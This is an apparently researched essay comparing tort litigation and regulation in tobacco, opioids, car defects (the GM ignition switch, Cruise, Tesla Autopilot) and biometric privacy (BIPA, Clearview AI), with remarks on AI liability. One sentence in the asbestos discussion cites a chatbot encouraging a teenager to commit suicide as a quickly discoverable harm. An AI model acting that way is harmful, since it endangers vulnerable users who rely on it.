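Lawsuits over tobacco came quickly. In 1950, large studies in the United States and Britain found that lung cancer patients were much more likely than other people to have smoked heavily, and the first smoker's suit followed in 1954. Over the next forty years, plaintiffs brought more than 200 claims against cigarette companies, and Rabin (2008) reports in *Tobacco Control Strategies* that none succeeded. In 1988, a jury awarded $400,000 to the husband of Rose Cipollone, a smoker who had died of lung cancer, but an appeals court threw out the award.

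Cost was one reason. *A Sociolegal History of the Tobacco Tort Litigation* (Rabin 1992) describes how the companies set out to make every case as expensive as possible and never offered to settle. This works because injury lawyers in the United States usually get paid only if they win. If a smoker's lawyer would receive a third of a $600,000 award, but the company's motions and witness interviews force the lawyer to do $1 million of work, the lawyer loses $800,000 even after winning. A few cases like that discourage other lawyers from taking similar ones. In Shavell's model, the companies were reducing q, the chance that a victim sues.

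Smokers also had to overcome a defence called assumption of risk, which holds that people who knowingly accept a danger cannot make somebody else pay for it. This defence "hovered like a storm cloud" over smokers' claims, according to an essay published by the Norwegian government. Juries often agreed that smokers had chosen to smoke. The companies benefited from this argument even while publicly disputing that smoking caused cancer.

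Federal law made it even harder for plaintiffs to win. From 1966 every packet had to carry a health warning, which helped the companies argue that smokers knew the risk. In Cipollone (1992), the Supreme Court ruled that the federal labelling law also preempted many claims that the companies should have given stronger warnings after 1969. A weak rule can therefore leave the public worse protected than no rule would, if it blocks lawsuits without making the product safer.

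### The state suits and the Master Settlement

In the early 1990s, company documents revealed that the tobacco industry had suppressed information about health risks and marketed to teenagers. Experienced injury lawyers who had avoided tobacco cases then became interested, and some filed a class action, *Castano*, for as many as 40 million addicted smokers. A trial judge allowed it, but the Fifth Circuit rejected the class in 1996, partly because each smoker's case raised different questions about what that person had believed and chosen. Later that year, an individual smoker in Florida won a jury verdict that eventually survived appeal, the industry's first lasting defeat.

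A second group of lawyers found a way around the defense that smokers had chosen to smoke. In May 1994 Mississippi sued the tobacco companies for the money it had spent on treating poor smokers. Because the state was suing over its own spending, the companies could not easily argue that it had accepted the risk. Mississippi claimed that the industry had enriched itself unjustly at taxpayers' expense. Rabin considers this argument circular, because the companies profited unjustly only if they were responsible for the smokers' illnesses, which smokers had failed to prove. No appeals court settled the question. By the summer of 1997 forty states had sued, and the industry faced a possible jury trial in each.

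The tobacco companies settled with Mississippi, Florida, Texas and Minnesota for about $40 billion. In the Master Settlement Agreement of November 1998, they agreed to pay the other 46 states $206 billion over 25 years, stop advertising on billboards and limit their sponsorship of events. The Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that free speech rights and federal law prevent states from imposing some restrictions of this kind, so the settlement included promises that a legislature might not have been able to require.

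The agreement ended all the states' claims for the cost of treating smokers, but it omitted two measures from an earlier proposal that had failed in Congress. One would have fined the companies if teenage smoking did not fall on schedule. The other would have acknowledged that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had the power to regulate cigarettes. The FDA had claimed that power in 1996, but the Supreme Court ruled in 2000 that Congress had not granted it. Congress granted it in 2009, 45 years after the US Surgeon General reported that smoking causes lung cancer.

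Private plaintiffs accomplished much less. Flight attendants who had breathed passengers' smoke settled a class action for $349 million. The settlement set up a research foundation but paid the attendants nothing. A Florida jury awarded another class $144.8 billion in punitive damages, but the state's supreme court threw out the award in 2006. Some individual smokers won large sums, including $50 million in punitive damages in one case, but waited through years of appeals to collect.

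### How much the settlement reduced smoking

The 1998 tobacco settlement reduced smoking mainly by making cigarettes more expensive. Rabin cites an estimate that it raised the price of a pack by 39 cents, while Levy and Meara, in *The Effect of the 1998 Master Settlement Agreement on Prenatal Smoking*, put the increase at 45 cents, or 21%. Most studies find that a 10% rise in price cuts cigarette purchases by 3% to 5%, so a 21% rise should cut them by about 6% to 10%. Consumption per adult fell by 7.9% between 1998 and 1999, although it was already declining.

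*The impact of the master settlement agreement on cigarette consumption* (Sloan and Trogdon, 2004) used a national sample from 1990 to 2002 to separate the effect of the settlements from other trends. Its estimate for 2002 appears below, next to the effect of smoke-free workplace laws reported in studies that Rabin cites.

| Measure | Effect |
|---|---|
| State settlements, by 2002 | Smoking rate 13% lower at ages 18–20 and over 65, and 5% lower at ages 21–64 |
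| Smoke-free workplace laws | Smoking rate 3.8–6% lower; remaining smokers consume 2–14% less |
| 10% price rise from any cause | 3–5% fewer cigarettes bought |

The tobacco settlements reduced smoking among most adults about as much as a law against smoking at work would, and by more among the young. But Levy and Meara examined 10 million birth records and found that smoking during pregnancy fell much less than expected from the price rise. The USDA Economic Research Service (2003) also reported a smaller drop in consumption than expected. *Tobacco Regulation through Litigation* describes how the companies spent more on discounts after the settlement, which is one possible reason for the smaller drops.

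States could have obtained the same price rise through taxes, without suing. California voters raised the cigarette tax by 25 cents a packet in 1988, ten years before the settlement. Most states were slow to follow, but the suits may have changed that. Average cigarette taxes rose by nearly 90% between 1998 and 2002, and in *Cigarette Taxes and the Master Settlement Agreement*, Trogdon and Sloan (2006) attribute part of the rise to the litigation. Counting only the settlement payments therefore understates the suits' effect.

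Even so, more than four-fifths of the fall in American adult smoking between 1965 and 2005 came before the Master Settlement, in years when smokers' suits were failing. About 42% of adults smoked in 1965, just under 25% in 1997 and just under 21% in 2005. By the time of the settlement, government health reports had warned the public, broadcasters had carried antismoking messages and then stopped showing cigarette advertisements, and cities and states had been restricting smoking in public places since the 1970s. The tobacco companies had powerful allies in Congress, but small groups of campaigners could beat them in city councils. Rabin concludes that information, smoking bans and taxes did the most to reduce smoking, while litigation had a "highly visible but limited role".

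The states also spent little of the money on helping people to quit. They spent most of it on other projects, many of them unrelated to health.

### Opioids: a regulated product

Opioids differ from asbestos and early cigarettes because two federal agencies had strong powers over them from the start. A company cannot sell a prescription drug without the FDA's approval. The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) registers the manufacturers and distributors of addictive drugs and decides how much of each drug the industry may produce each year.

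The FDA approved OxyContin, a slow-release form of the opioid oxycodone, in December 1995, with a label suggesting that slow release would make the drug less attractive to people who misuse drugs. Its manufacturer, Purdue Pharma, promoted it heavily for common kinds of pain. By 2000 doctors and prosecutors in Maine, Virginia and Kentucky were reporting addiction, overdoses and a trade in crushed tablets. The FDA responded within about a year. In July 2001 it had the reassuring sentence removed from the label and its most serious type of warning added. But doctors could still prescribe the drug as widely as before, and the DEA allowed oxycodone production to more than quadruple between 2002 and 2013.

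Patients who sued Purdue were mostly unsuccessful. The company could blame them for misusing the drug, much as tobacco companies could blame smokers, and it could also blame the doctors who had prescribed it. West Virginia's attorney general sued in 2001 and settled three years later for $10 million, a small sum compared with the more than $1 billion a year that the drug earned.

Federal prosecutors had more success at first. In May 2007 a Purdue company pleaded guilty to misleading doctors about the risk of addiction, and the company and three executives agreed to pay about $635 million. The penalty did not keep Purdue within the law. In 2020 the company pleaded guilty to further federal crimes, for conduct that began in the same month as the first plea and lasted about ten years.

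The main wave of opioid suits began in 2014, when Chicago and two California counties sued manufacturers. More than 3,000 cities, counties, states and tribes eventually sued manufacturers, distributors and pharmacies. A federal judge in Ohio managed most of these cases together from December 2017. Many relied on public nuisance, an old doctrine against conduct that harms a whole community, such as blocking a road or fouling a river. Courts disagreed on whether it covers selling a legal drug. An Oklahoma judge ordered Johnson & Johnson to pay $465 million in 2019, but the state's supreme court overturned the judgment two years later.

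Most of the opioid defendants settled anyway. In 2022 Johnson & Johnson and the three largest distributors completed a $26 billion agreement, which required the distributors to share data to detect suspicious orders. Settlements across the industry now exceed $50 billion. Purdue filed for bankruptcy in 2019, and the Supreme Court rejected its first plan in 2024 because it would have protected the Sackler family, which owned the company, from lawsuits without the consent of everyone who might sue. A judge approved a new plan worth about $7.4 billion in November 2025. The governments had learned from tobacco, and the 2022 agreement requires them to spend most of the money addressing the opioid epidemic.

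Between West Virginia's suit and the 2022 agreement, roughly 700,000 Americans died of opioid overdoses. Annual deaths rose from about 8,000 in 1999 to more than 18,000 in 2007 and about 82,000 in 2022. Most of the later victims had taken illegally made fentanyl, which suits against drug companies could not have removed from the illegal market. Prescriptions are a better measure of what the industry did, and they fell by over 40% between 2012 and 2020. The lawsuits may have contributed, but so did new medical guidelines, state databases that track prescriptions, and limits set by insurers. Most of the decline came before the companies had paid much. It may also have come too late for people who were already addicted, some of whom turned to heroin when prescription opioids became harder to obtain or crush.

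### Lawsuits and regulators on the same clock

| Years from the first good evidence | Asbestos (1929) | Cigarettes (1950) | Opioids (2000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suit that opened the litigation | 40 | 4 | 1 |
| First binding federal requirement | 42 | 15 | 1 |
| First lasting win or settlement for a plaintiff | 44 (private) | 46 (private) | 4 (state) |
| First nationwide settlement | None | 48 (states) | 22 (states and localities) |
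| Start of a lasting fall in use | 44 | 15 | 12 |

Plaintiffs acted before regulators on asbestos and tobacco, and at about the same time on opioids. In all three industries, however, the federal government imposed the first binding constraint. It set a very high exposure limit for asbestos, and required a mild warning on cigarette packets and a stronger warning on an opioid label. None of these requirements stopped the companies from selling nearly as much as before. Lawsuits took longer to constrain the companies but eventually cost them far more.

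Asbestos is the strongest evidence that lawsuits can change a whole industry. The threat of claims probably helped push manufacturers to other materials while the courts were blocking the federal ban. Tobacco is evidence against this, because smoking began to fall in 1965, about three decades before any smoker won a lasting verdict. Opioid lawsuits and new restrictions on prescribing came so close together that their effects are hard to separate.

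Of the three industries, only asbestos was checked mainly by lawsuits from injured people and their families. States obtained about $246 billion from the tobacco companies, far more than smokers won, and nearly all of the money from opioid lawsuits went to governments. A state could claim enough to threaten a whole industry, and it did not have to defend a smoker's or patient's own choices. The tobacco and opioid cases are therefore weak evidence for private enforcement.

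Private lawyers deserve part of the credit for the states' tobacco cases. Many states hired private firms that paid the costs in return for a share of any winnings, and some of those firms' lawyers had learned to run mass litigation in the asbestos cases. Without private asbestos suits, the states might have had nobody able and willing to sue the tobacco industry.

AI suits need not take as long as asbestos and tobacco litigation, which, as the R Street Institute rightly says, brought accountability far too late. Borel had inhaled asbestos dust for 33 years before he had a diagnosis to sue over. When a chatbot encourages a teenager to commit suicide, the family may find the conversation within days. Harms that spread slowly or leave no record, such as a gradual loss of skills among people who rely on AI, would be more like asbestos.

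## Cars, from ignition switches to driving software

American car makers have faced both a federal safety regulator and constant lawsuits since the late 1960s, which makes it possible to compare how quickly the two checks act on the same defect. Congress created what is now NHTSA mainly to write rules that would force manufacturers to adopt safer technology. The agency lost badly when manufacturers challenged those rules in court, but judges readily upheld its recalls. By the mid-1980s it had largely replaced rulemaking with recalls, according to Mashaw and Harfst's *From Command and Control to Collaboration and Deference*.

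A recall depends on evidence of a defect. Manufacturers certify that their own cars meet federal standards, so they don't need NHTSA's approval to sell a new model. NHTSA looks for problems once the cars are on sale. Its staff screen complaints, open a preliminary evaluation if they see a pattern, and begin a longer engineering analysis if the pattern holds up. The agency can order a recall, but it must prove the defect in court if the manufacturer resists, so most recalls are voluntary, at least formally.

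Investigations can stay open for years. The consultancy Stout (2021) found 15 preliminary evaluations that had been open for more than a year and one investigation that had been open for 14 years. NHTSA closed 11 preliminary evaluations in 2020, and six of them led to recalls.

### The switch that turned off the airbags

In the mid-2000s General Motors (GM) sold the Chevrolet Cobalt and several other small cars with an ignition switch that turned too easily. A spring-loaded pin, the detent plunger, should have held the key in the "run" position. It was too short, so a heavy key ring or a knock from the driver's knee could turn the key to "accessory". The engine then stalled, the power steering and power brakes failed, and the airbags would not inflate in a crash.

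GM engineers knew about the stalling by 2004 but treated it as an inconvenience. In 2005 they considered several fixes and rejected them all. *The GM Ignition Switch Recall*, the record of a U.S. House of Representatives hearing, describes their reasoning about cost. A document published by the Senate Commerce Committee explains that they focused on cost because they did not realise the problem was a safety defect.

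In 2006 Ray DeGiorgio, the engineer who had approved the original switch, authorised a stronger one but kept the old part number, so anyone who looked up the part would have thought GM had never changed it. For years GM's investigators could not explain why accident data for Cobalts differed so much before and after the 2008 model year.

NHTSA missed the defect twice. In 2007 the head of its complaint-screening division proposed an investigation into airbags that had failed to inflate in Cobalts and the related Saturn Ion. A review panel saw no clear trend and rejected the proposal. Staff reconsidered in 2010 but again opened no investigation. By then the agency had the likely explanation in its files. A Wisconsin state trooper and a university team hired by NHTSA had both pointed to the ignition switch in 2007 after studying the same fatal crash. NHTSA later admitted that its staff had not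 properly understood how the airbags worked.

In 2011, after Toyota's recalls for sudden acceleration, the Transportation Department's inspector general gave NHTSA ten recommendations for finding defects better (DOT Office of Inspector General, 2016). An audit after the GM recall still found the agency's processes for collecting safety data "insufficient", according to Schlabs in *Getting Defective Vehicles Off the Road*.

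### What the Melton family's lawsuit found

Brooke Melton, a 29-year-old nurse, died in March 2010 after her Cobalt stalled on a Georgia highway. Her parents sued GM in 2011. The car's data recorder showed that the key had moved out of "run" just before the crash, and the family's lawyer, Lance Cooper, hired an engineer named Mark Hood to find out why.

Hood collected switches from wrecked Cobalts in salvage yards and measured the force needed to turn each one, according to NSPE, a society of professional engineers. He then X-rayed the switches and took them apart. The switches that were harder to turn had a different plunger. His firm, McSwain Engineering (2014), measured the plunger's height as 3.7 millimetres in a 2006 switch and 5.1 millimetres in a 2008 switch.

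GM's own investigators learned of the change from Hood. MPR News' *Engineer's 'switch from hell' began GM recall woes* (2014) summarises the findings of Anton Valukas, a lawyer GM hired to examine its failures. GM's outside lawyers had been warning since 2011 that the airbag problem could lead to costly verdicts. Company lawyers asked for another internal investigation, but the engineer in charge discounted the ignition switch as a cause, and two years of work produced nothing. The outside lawyers called Hood's discovery a "bombshell". Even then, nobody immediately told GM's recall committee about the deaths, and the committee delayed again.

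GM settled with the Meltons for $5 million in September 2013 and recalled some of the affected cars five months later. *Defective Products Justice*, by the family's lawyers at Beasley Allen, reports that the Meltons alerted NHTSA on 19 February 2014. GM roughly doubled the recall within a week and eventually extended it to 2.6 million vehicles. The Meltons then sued again, alleging that DeGiorgio had lied under oath when he denied knowing about the new part. Claims Journal's *Lawyer Wants to Revive GM Ignition Switch Death Lawsuit* (2014) reports that they would not have settled had they known.

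The Melton suit uncovered in about two years a defect that NHTSA had missed for seven. Internal documents alone would probably not have revealed it, because GM's records concealed the change to the switch. The discovery depended on someone having a reason to pay for salvage-yard switches and X-rays.

But the Meltons could not warn other drivers, because in December 2011 both sides had agreed to a protective order that kept the evidence confidential. *Secrecy by Stipulation* (Engstrom, Engstrom and colleagues, 2024) quotes the judge's explanation that "[t]he role of litigation is not to regulate GM." People continued to die in the cars while the order was in force. NHTSA's former chief counsel said that the agency could have acted sooner if it had seen the evidence, so the delay before the recall was due partly to the lawsuit's secrecy and not only to NHTSA's mistakes.

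### The deaths and the payments

GM at first linked 13 deaths to the ignition switch. Its compensation fund later accepted claims for 124 deaths and 275 injuries. The fund's administrator, not a court, decided which claims qualified, and the totals leave out any victims whose families never applied.

In May 2014 NHTSA fined GM $35 million for reporting the defect late. That was the most the law allowed.

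| Payment by GM | Amount |
|---|---|
| NHTSA fine, 2014 | $35 million |
| Settlement of federal criminal charges, 2015 | $900 million |
| Compensation fund for victims | $594 million |
| Settlements with other victims and with shareholders, 2015 | $575 million |
| Settlement with state attorneys general, 2017 | $120 million |
| Settlement with car owners, 2020 | $120 million |

NHTSA's $35 million fine was about 1.5% of the total in the table, while private claimants received 55%. The fine was too small to matter much to a company of GM's size, and Congress tripled the maximum fine in 2015. GM also had to let NHTSA supervise how it handled safety defects, which may have affected its behaviour more than the fine did.

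Most of the private payments came after the recall, when GM had already admitted the defect. Before the recall, victims had to prove the cause of their crashes, which the company's records obscured. Many claims remained difficult afterwards. In 2016, the jury in the first ignition-switch case to reach a verdict found the car unreasonably dangerous but decided that the switch had not caused the crash. Owners who said the defect had reduced the value of their cars claimed more than $77 billion. The judge ruled that they could not prove this loss, and they settled for less than 1% of the amount claimed, according to *In re General Motors LLC Ignition Switch Litigation* by Cornerstone Research, which GM's law firm had retained for the case.

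The scandal also seems to have made the industry more cautious. *(Still) "Unsafe at Any Speed"* (Steinzor, 2015) reports that manufacturers recalled 64 million vehicles in 2014, more than in the previous three years combined. But faulty airbags from the supplier Takata accounted for some of those recalls, and manufacturers had also seen what happened to Toyota. Steinzor credits a private lawsuit with forcing GM to acknowledge that the airbags were disabled when the engine stalled.

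### How often lawsuits lead to recalls

Reynolds (2017), in *The Role of Private Litigation in the Automotive Recall Process*, looked for a wider pattern of lawsuits finding defects before regulators do, which one famous case cannot establish. The Center for Justice & Democracy's *Litigation's Safety Role* (2019), a summary by a group that defends injury lawsuits, lists six recalls that Reynolds examined. They include recalls of the GM ignition switch, Takata's airbags, the Dodge Charger's headlamps, and the Chevrolet Malibu's power steering. In all six, lawsuits came before the recall and revealed either a defect that manufacturers and regulators did not know about or its full extent.

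Reynolds also found that recalls following litigation were four times larger on average than other recalls. The vast majority involved more dangerous defects, often in parts critical to protecting the people in the car.

These six histories are good evidence that lawyers' investigations can contribute to important recalls, but much weaker evidence of how often they do. Manufacturers announce hundreds of recalls a year, and six that followed lawsuits cannot show what share depended on a suit for the decisive information.

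The difference in size is also hard to interpret. A defect in three million cars will injure more people than the same defect in thirty thousand, and so attract more lawsuits, even if the lawsuits contribute nothing to the recall. Dangerous defects attract more lawsuits for the same reason. To measure how much lawsuits contribute, a researcher would need to sample recalls at random and find out who discovered each defect.

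### Cruise: 22 days

GM later owned Cruise, which ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. Unlike an ordinary new car, a driverless car in California needs a permit from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) before it can use public roads.

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi braked but hit her, then stopped. Its software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact and made the car pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

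Cruise met DMV officials the next day to show them video of the collision. The DMV later said the video ended when the car first stopped, and that it learned of the dragging from another agency. Lawyers hired by Cruise concluded that employees had tried to play the full video but had connection problems, and that they never mentioned the dragging aloud.

The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, 22 days after the collision. Its main reasons were that the cars were not safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented information about their safety. Cruise stopped its driverless cars across the country two days later, and in November it recalled the software in 950 vehicles. GM stopped funding the taxi service in December 2024.

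The pedestrian reached a private settlement with Cruise, reportedly for at least $8 million, but by then the taxis had been off the road for months. Federal penalties also came later. Cruise paid NHTSA $1.5 million for incomplete crash reports and paid $500,000 to settle a criminal charge that it had submitted a false one.

The DMV was slower if we count from the first signs of danger. San Francisco's fire department had complained for months that driverless taxis were getting in the way of emergency crews. In August 2023, after a Cruise taxi collided with a fire engine, the DMV had the company halve its fleet but let the rest keep running.

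### Tesla's Autopilot: a recall after seven years

Tesla's Autopilot steers a car within its lane and keeps its distance from the vehicle ahead, but the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over. Because the driver remains responsible, Tesla did not need a driverless permit to sell Autopilot.

In May 2016 a Tesla using Autopilot drove into the side of a lorry in Florida, killing the Tesla's driver. NHTSA investigated and closed the case in January 2017 without finding a defect. Later that year the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but cannot order recalls, faulted Autopilot's design for letting drivers stop paying attention for long periods and use the system on roads it was not designed for. It recommended that manufacturers prevent both.

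NHTSA opened a new investigation in August 2021, after Teslas using driver assistance hit vehicles at 11 emergency scenes. In December 2023 Tesla agreed to recall about two million cars, nearly all it had sold in the United States, although it disputed NHTSA's analysis. The recall was a software update that added more warnings to keep drivers attentive. It came 28 months after the investigation opened and seven and a half years after the Florida crash.

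The update may not have been enough. When NHTSA closed its investigation in April 2024, it had identified 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse of Autopilot apparently played a part. It immediately opened a second investigation, into the recall, because updated cars had continued to crash. Owners also had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it.

Tesla could carry out a software recall faster than the ignition-switch recall because it could update the cars without a visit to a dealer. But the faster repair did not shorten the argument over whether there was a defect. In many crashes the driver had also been careless, so NHTSA had to show that Tesla should have designed the system to account for inattentive drivers.

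### Benavides v. Tesla

A jury considered the same question about a crash that happened two years before NHTSA's second investigation. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Model S on Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injured Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside the SUV.

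Her family sued Tesla in 2021, and Angulo joined the suit. They argued that Tesla should have stopped drivers from using Autopilot on roads like this one, and that its advertising had made drivers too confident. Tesla blamed McGee, who had his foot on the accelerator and accepted that he was at fault.

The suit also produced evidence that no agency had obtained. Tesla said it could not find important data from the crash, but a specialist hired by the plaintiffs recovered it from the car's computer. The data showed that Autopilot had detected obstacles ahead. Tesla said it had made a mistake and had not hidden anything.

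In August 2025 the jury held Tesla 33% responsible. It awarded $19.5 million to Benavides's estate, $23.1 million to Angulo and $200 million in punitive damages, about $243 million in all (Claims Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026). Tesla had rejected a $60 million settlement (Electrek, 2026). The company asked for a new ruling or a new trial, but in February 2026 Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict, finding that the evidence "more than supported" it.

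Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama, and the appeal is pending. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that Tesla's conduct was not bad enough to justify punitive damages, since the jury put most of the blame on the driver. Business groups led by the Chamber of Commerce also object to the design claim. They argue that the verdict would expand the law by requiring manufacturers to adopt features that are not standard in the industry, according to the summary of their brief in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026). This is a serious objection for a new technology, but if standard practice always counted as reasonable, an entire industry could avoid liability by leaving out the same precaution.

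Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Georgia and Alabama also sided with Tesla, asking the court to throw out the judgment or at least limit punitive damages to three times compensatory damages. That limit would reduce punitive damages from $200 million to about $128 million, counting only Tesla's share of the compensation.

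The verdict came more than six years after the crash and 20 months after the recall. It does not require Tesla to change Autopilot. But Electrek reports dozens of similar cases, and the prospect of losing several might persuade the company to change it.

### Why Cruise stopped and Autopilot did not

The DMV acted faster than NHTSA mainly because it did not have to prove its case before taking the product off the road. Cruise needed a permit to operate, and the DMV could suspend that permit first and hear the company's objections later. NHTSA had to build a case against Autopilot while Tesla went on selling cars. The DMV's order also affected only a few hundred taxis, while switching off Autopilot would have affected two million owners.

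The power to license companies does not always make a regulator fast. Tesla needs DMV licences to make and sell cars in California. In July 2022 the department accused it of misleading customers with the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving", but it had to prove the accusation at a hearing before it could suspend those licences. The ruling against Tesla came in December 2025, and in February 2026 the company avoided a halt to its sales by changing its marketing. The case took 43 months, compared with 22 days for Cruise, because the DMV had the power of immediate suspension over driverless cars but could not use it over Tesla's advertising.

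Most AI products resemble Autopilot more than Cruise in this respect, because a company does not need a permit to release a chatbot. A regulator would usually have to prove a violation before stopping one.

Fear of lawsuits can also make dangers harder to discover. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, expects liability to discourage AI developers from investigating and disclosing poorly understood risks. GM had done something similar, training employees to avoid words such as "defect" and "dangerous" in their reports. Hood still found the defect because he could buy the switches from salvage yards and take them apart. An injured person's expert cannot examine an AI model in this way if it runs only on its developer's servers, unless a court orders the company to provide access.

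## Statutory damages as a substitute for proving loss

The owners of GM's recalled cars recovered little because they could not prove a loss, and this problem is even more common in privacy cases. If a company scans a million faces without permission, each person has arguably lost something, but hardly anyone could put a dollar value on the loss or would pay a lawyer to try.

With statutory damages, a legislature fixes a sum for each violation, and a plaintiff who proves the violation collects that sum without showing any loss. A class action then combines the small claims into a case worth a lawyer's time. In Shavell's terms, this raises both the chance of a suit and the amount at stake.

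### A worked example

In this invented example, a photo app with two million users in one state wants to sort their pictures by face. It would earn $30 million more by not asking permission, because many users would refuse. The scanning would do $25 of harm to each user's privacy, or $50 million in all, but no user could prove the harm in court.

Under the first law, each user can claim $1,000, so the company could owe $2 billion. There is a 40% chance that lawyers bring a class action and settle it for 5% of that $2 billion. Under the second law, only an agency can act. It has a 25% chance of bringing a successful case and can fine the company at most $5 million.

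| | $1,000 per person | Capped agency fine |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a successful case | 40% | 25% |
| Payment if the case succeeds | $100 million | $5 million |
| Expected cost | $40 million | $1.25 million |
| Gain from not asking | $30 million | $30 million |
| Cheaper choice for the company | Ask permission | Don't ask |

Most of the difference comes from the cap. An agency with the same 25% chance of success could also change the company's decision if it could fine the company more than $120 million.

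The fixed sum can easily be too high or too low. For the company's expected payment to equal the harm, the sum per person should be the harm divided by the chance of paying, which here is $25 ÷ 0.4, or $62.50. A jury that awarded the full $1,000 would make the company pay 40 times the harm. But if the app belonged to a start-up worth $10 million, the start-up would expect to pay at most $4 million, and it would go ahead without asking.

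### Illinois lets anyone sue

American states have tried both private lawsuits and regulators to enforce rules on biometric data, such as fingerprints and face scans. In 2008 Illinois passed the Biometric Information Privacy Act, which requires a company to notify people and get their written consent before it collects such data. The act's section on lawsuits, *740 ILCS 14/20*, lets a person recover $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one, or actual damages if they are higher. The winner can also recover lawyers' fees and ask for an injunction.

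For about seven years hardly anyone used the law. Then in 2015 Illinois residents sued Facebook over a feature that recognised faces in users' photos and suggested whom to tag. Employees also began to sue employers that recorded their hours with fingerprint scanners.

It was unclear whether these plaintiffs had to show any harm, because the act lets only a person "aggrieved" by a violation sue. The Illinois Supreme Court settled the question in January 2019. Stacy Rosenbach had sued the amusement park company Six Flags for taking her teenage son's thumbprint for a season pass. In *Rosenbach v. Six Flags Entertainment Corporation*, Chief Justice Karmeier (2019) wrote for a unanimous court that the boy could sue without showing actual harm. Balch & Bingham's *Illinois Supreme Court Finds Actual Harm Unnecessary for Standing* (2019) notes that nobody had alleged theft or misuse of his data,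 and that the ruling could affect hundreds of pending cases.

The court also assumed that companies could easily get consent. *Illinois Supreme Court Authorizes Biometric Lawsuits Without Any Allegation of Harm* (2019), a post on Eric Goldman's blog, argues that this is often untrue for photographs. An amusement park can ask its own customers, but a photo service has no practical way to ask strangers who appear in its users' pictures. The law therefore comes close to banning face recognition for such a service.

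Facebook agreed to pay $550 million in January 2020. The judge, James Donato, thought this was too little, so the company raised its offer to $650 million, which he approved in February 2021. According to TheWrap's *Facebook Reaches $650 Million Settlement in Facial Recognition Lawsuit*, users had filed 1,571,608 claims by December 2020, and each would get at least $345. About 6.9 million people were eligible, so the settlement was less than a tenth of what Facebook would have owed at $1,000 each. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that Donato still called it a "landmark result".

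The suit probably helped change the product too. JURIST's *Facebook settles landmark privacy class action suit for $650M* (2021) reports that Facebook made face recognition opt-in in 2019, partly in response to the suit. Under the settlement, the company turned the feature off by default worldwide and deleted existing face templates unless users consented to keep them. It shut the system down in November 2021.

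But regulators had also put pressure on Facebook. An FTC order of July 2019 required the company to get clear consent for new uses of face recognition. In Europe, Facebook had switched off tag suggestions in 2012 after a review by the Irish data protection commissioner, three years before anyone sued in Illinois. The Irish regulator acted faster than the Illinois plaintiffs, but its review did not help Americans.

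### Texas leaves it to the attorney general

Texas passed a similar law in 2009, with penalties of up to $25,000 per violation, but only the state's attorney general can enforce it. The law firm Hunton notes that the first suit under the act came 13 years later, in 2022, against Meta, Facebook's parent company. By then Meta had already shut down the system that the suit was about.

Meta settled with Texas in July 2024 for $1.4 billion, which the Texas Attorney General called the largest settlement ever won by a single state. The Texas Tribune (2024) reported that Meta would spread its payments over five years and admitted no wrongdoing. The attorney general's office would not say whether the money would go into the state's general fund. In May 2025 Google agreed to pay Texas $1.375 billion, though the settlement also covered claims about location tracking and private browsing.

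Texas won more than twice as much from Meta as Illinois users did, but it sued seven years later. The Illinois case probably made the Texas one easier by showing that the company would pay a large sum to avoid a trial.

An unused law can still influence companies. In January 2018 Google released a popular feature that matched people's selfies with faces in paintings, but withheld it from Illinois and Texas, even though Texas had not yet sued anyone under its law. Meta also excluded both states in 2024 when it began using face recognition to catch advertisements that misuse celebrities' faces. Large companies seem to take the risk of a very large penalty seriously even when only one official can impose it.

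### Clearview AI

Clearview AI is an American company that copies photographs from public websites and uses AI to turn each face into a searchable code. A customer who uploads a picture of a stranger can find other pictures of the same person and the web pages they came from. The New York Times revealed the company's practices in January 2020, and several people quickly filed class actions. That May, while opposing an injunction in one of these suits, Clearview told the court that it was cancelling the accounts of all its private customers.

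The American Civil Liberties Union and several groups representing people such as survivors of domestic violence sued under the Illinois law on 28 May 2020. According to the ACLU, they wanted the court to make Clearview delete the face scans of Illinois residents who had not consented and stop collecting new ones. They did not get that. But after the court refused to dismiss the case, Clearview agreed to a consent order, which a judge signed on 11 May 2022. ACLU's *In Big Win, Settlement Ensures Clearview AI Complies* lists its main terms:

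- Clearview may never give most private companies or individuals access to its database, anywhere in the United States.
- It may not give any Illinois agency access, including the police, for five years.
- It must let Illinois residents block their faces from search results.
- It may no longer give individual police officers free trials without their employers' knowledge.

Clearview's chief executive, Hoan Ton-That, told Biometric Update (2022) that the company already supplied its database only to government agencies. The order therefore cost Clearview little new business, but it permanently bound the company to a promise it could otherwise have abandoned. Clearview could still collect faces and sell searches to police elsewhere.

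The class actions for damages have gone worse. If just one million Illinois residents were in the database, Clearview would owe them at least $1 billion, more than four times the $225 million at which investors valued the whole company in January 2024. Clearview could not afford a large payment, so it offered the class what amounted to a 23% stake in its business, which meant that the people whose faces it had taken would profit from its growth. Bloomberg Tax's *Clearview AI Gets Settlement Approved in Face-Scan Privacy Case* (2025) reports that the judge valued this stake at $51.75 million.

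In July 2026 a federal appeals court threw out the settlement in *In re Clearview AI, Inc. Consumer Privacy Litigation* (Hamilton, 2026) because each Illinois resident would have received ten shares and most other Americans one, although nobody in the negotiations had represented the people who would get the least. Judge Hamilton had no objection in principle to paying the class with a stake in the company, or to a settlement that placed no new limits on its business. None of the eight original class representatives had accepted the deal, and the class's lead lawyers said some of them preferred to bankrupt Clearview by continuing the case.

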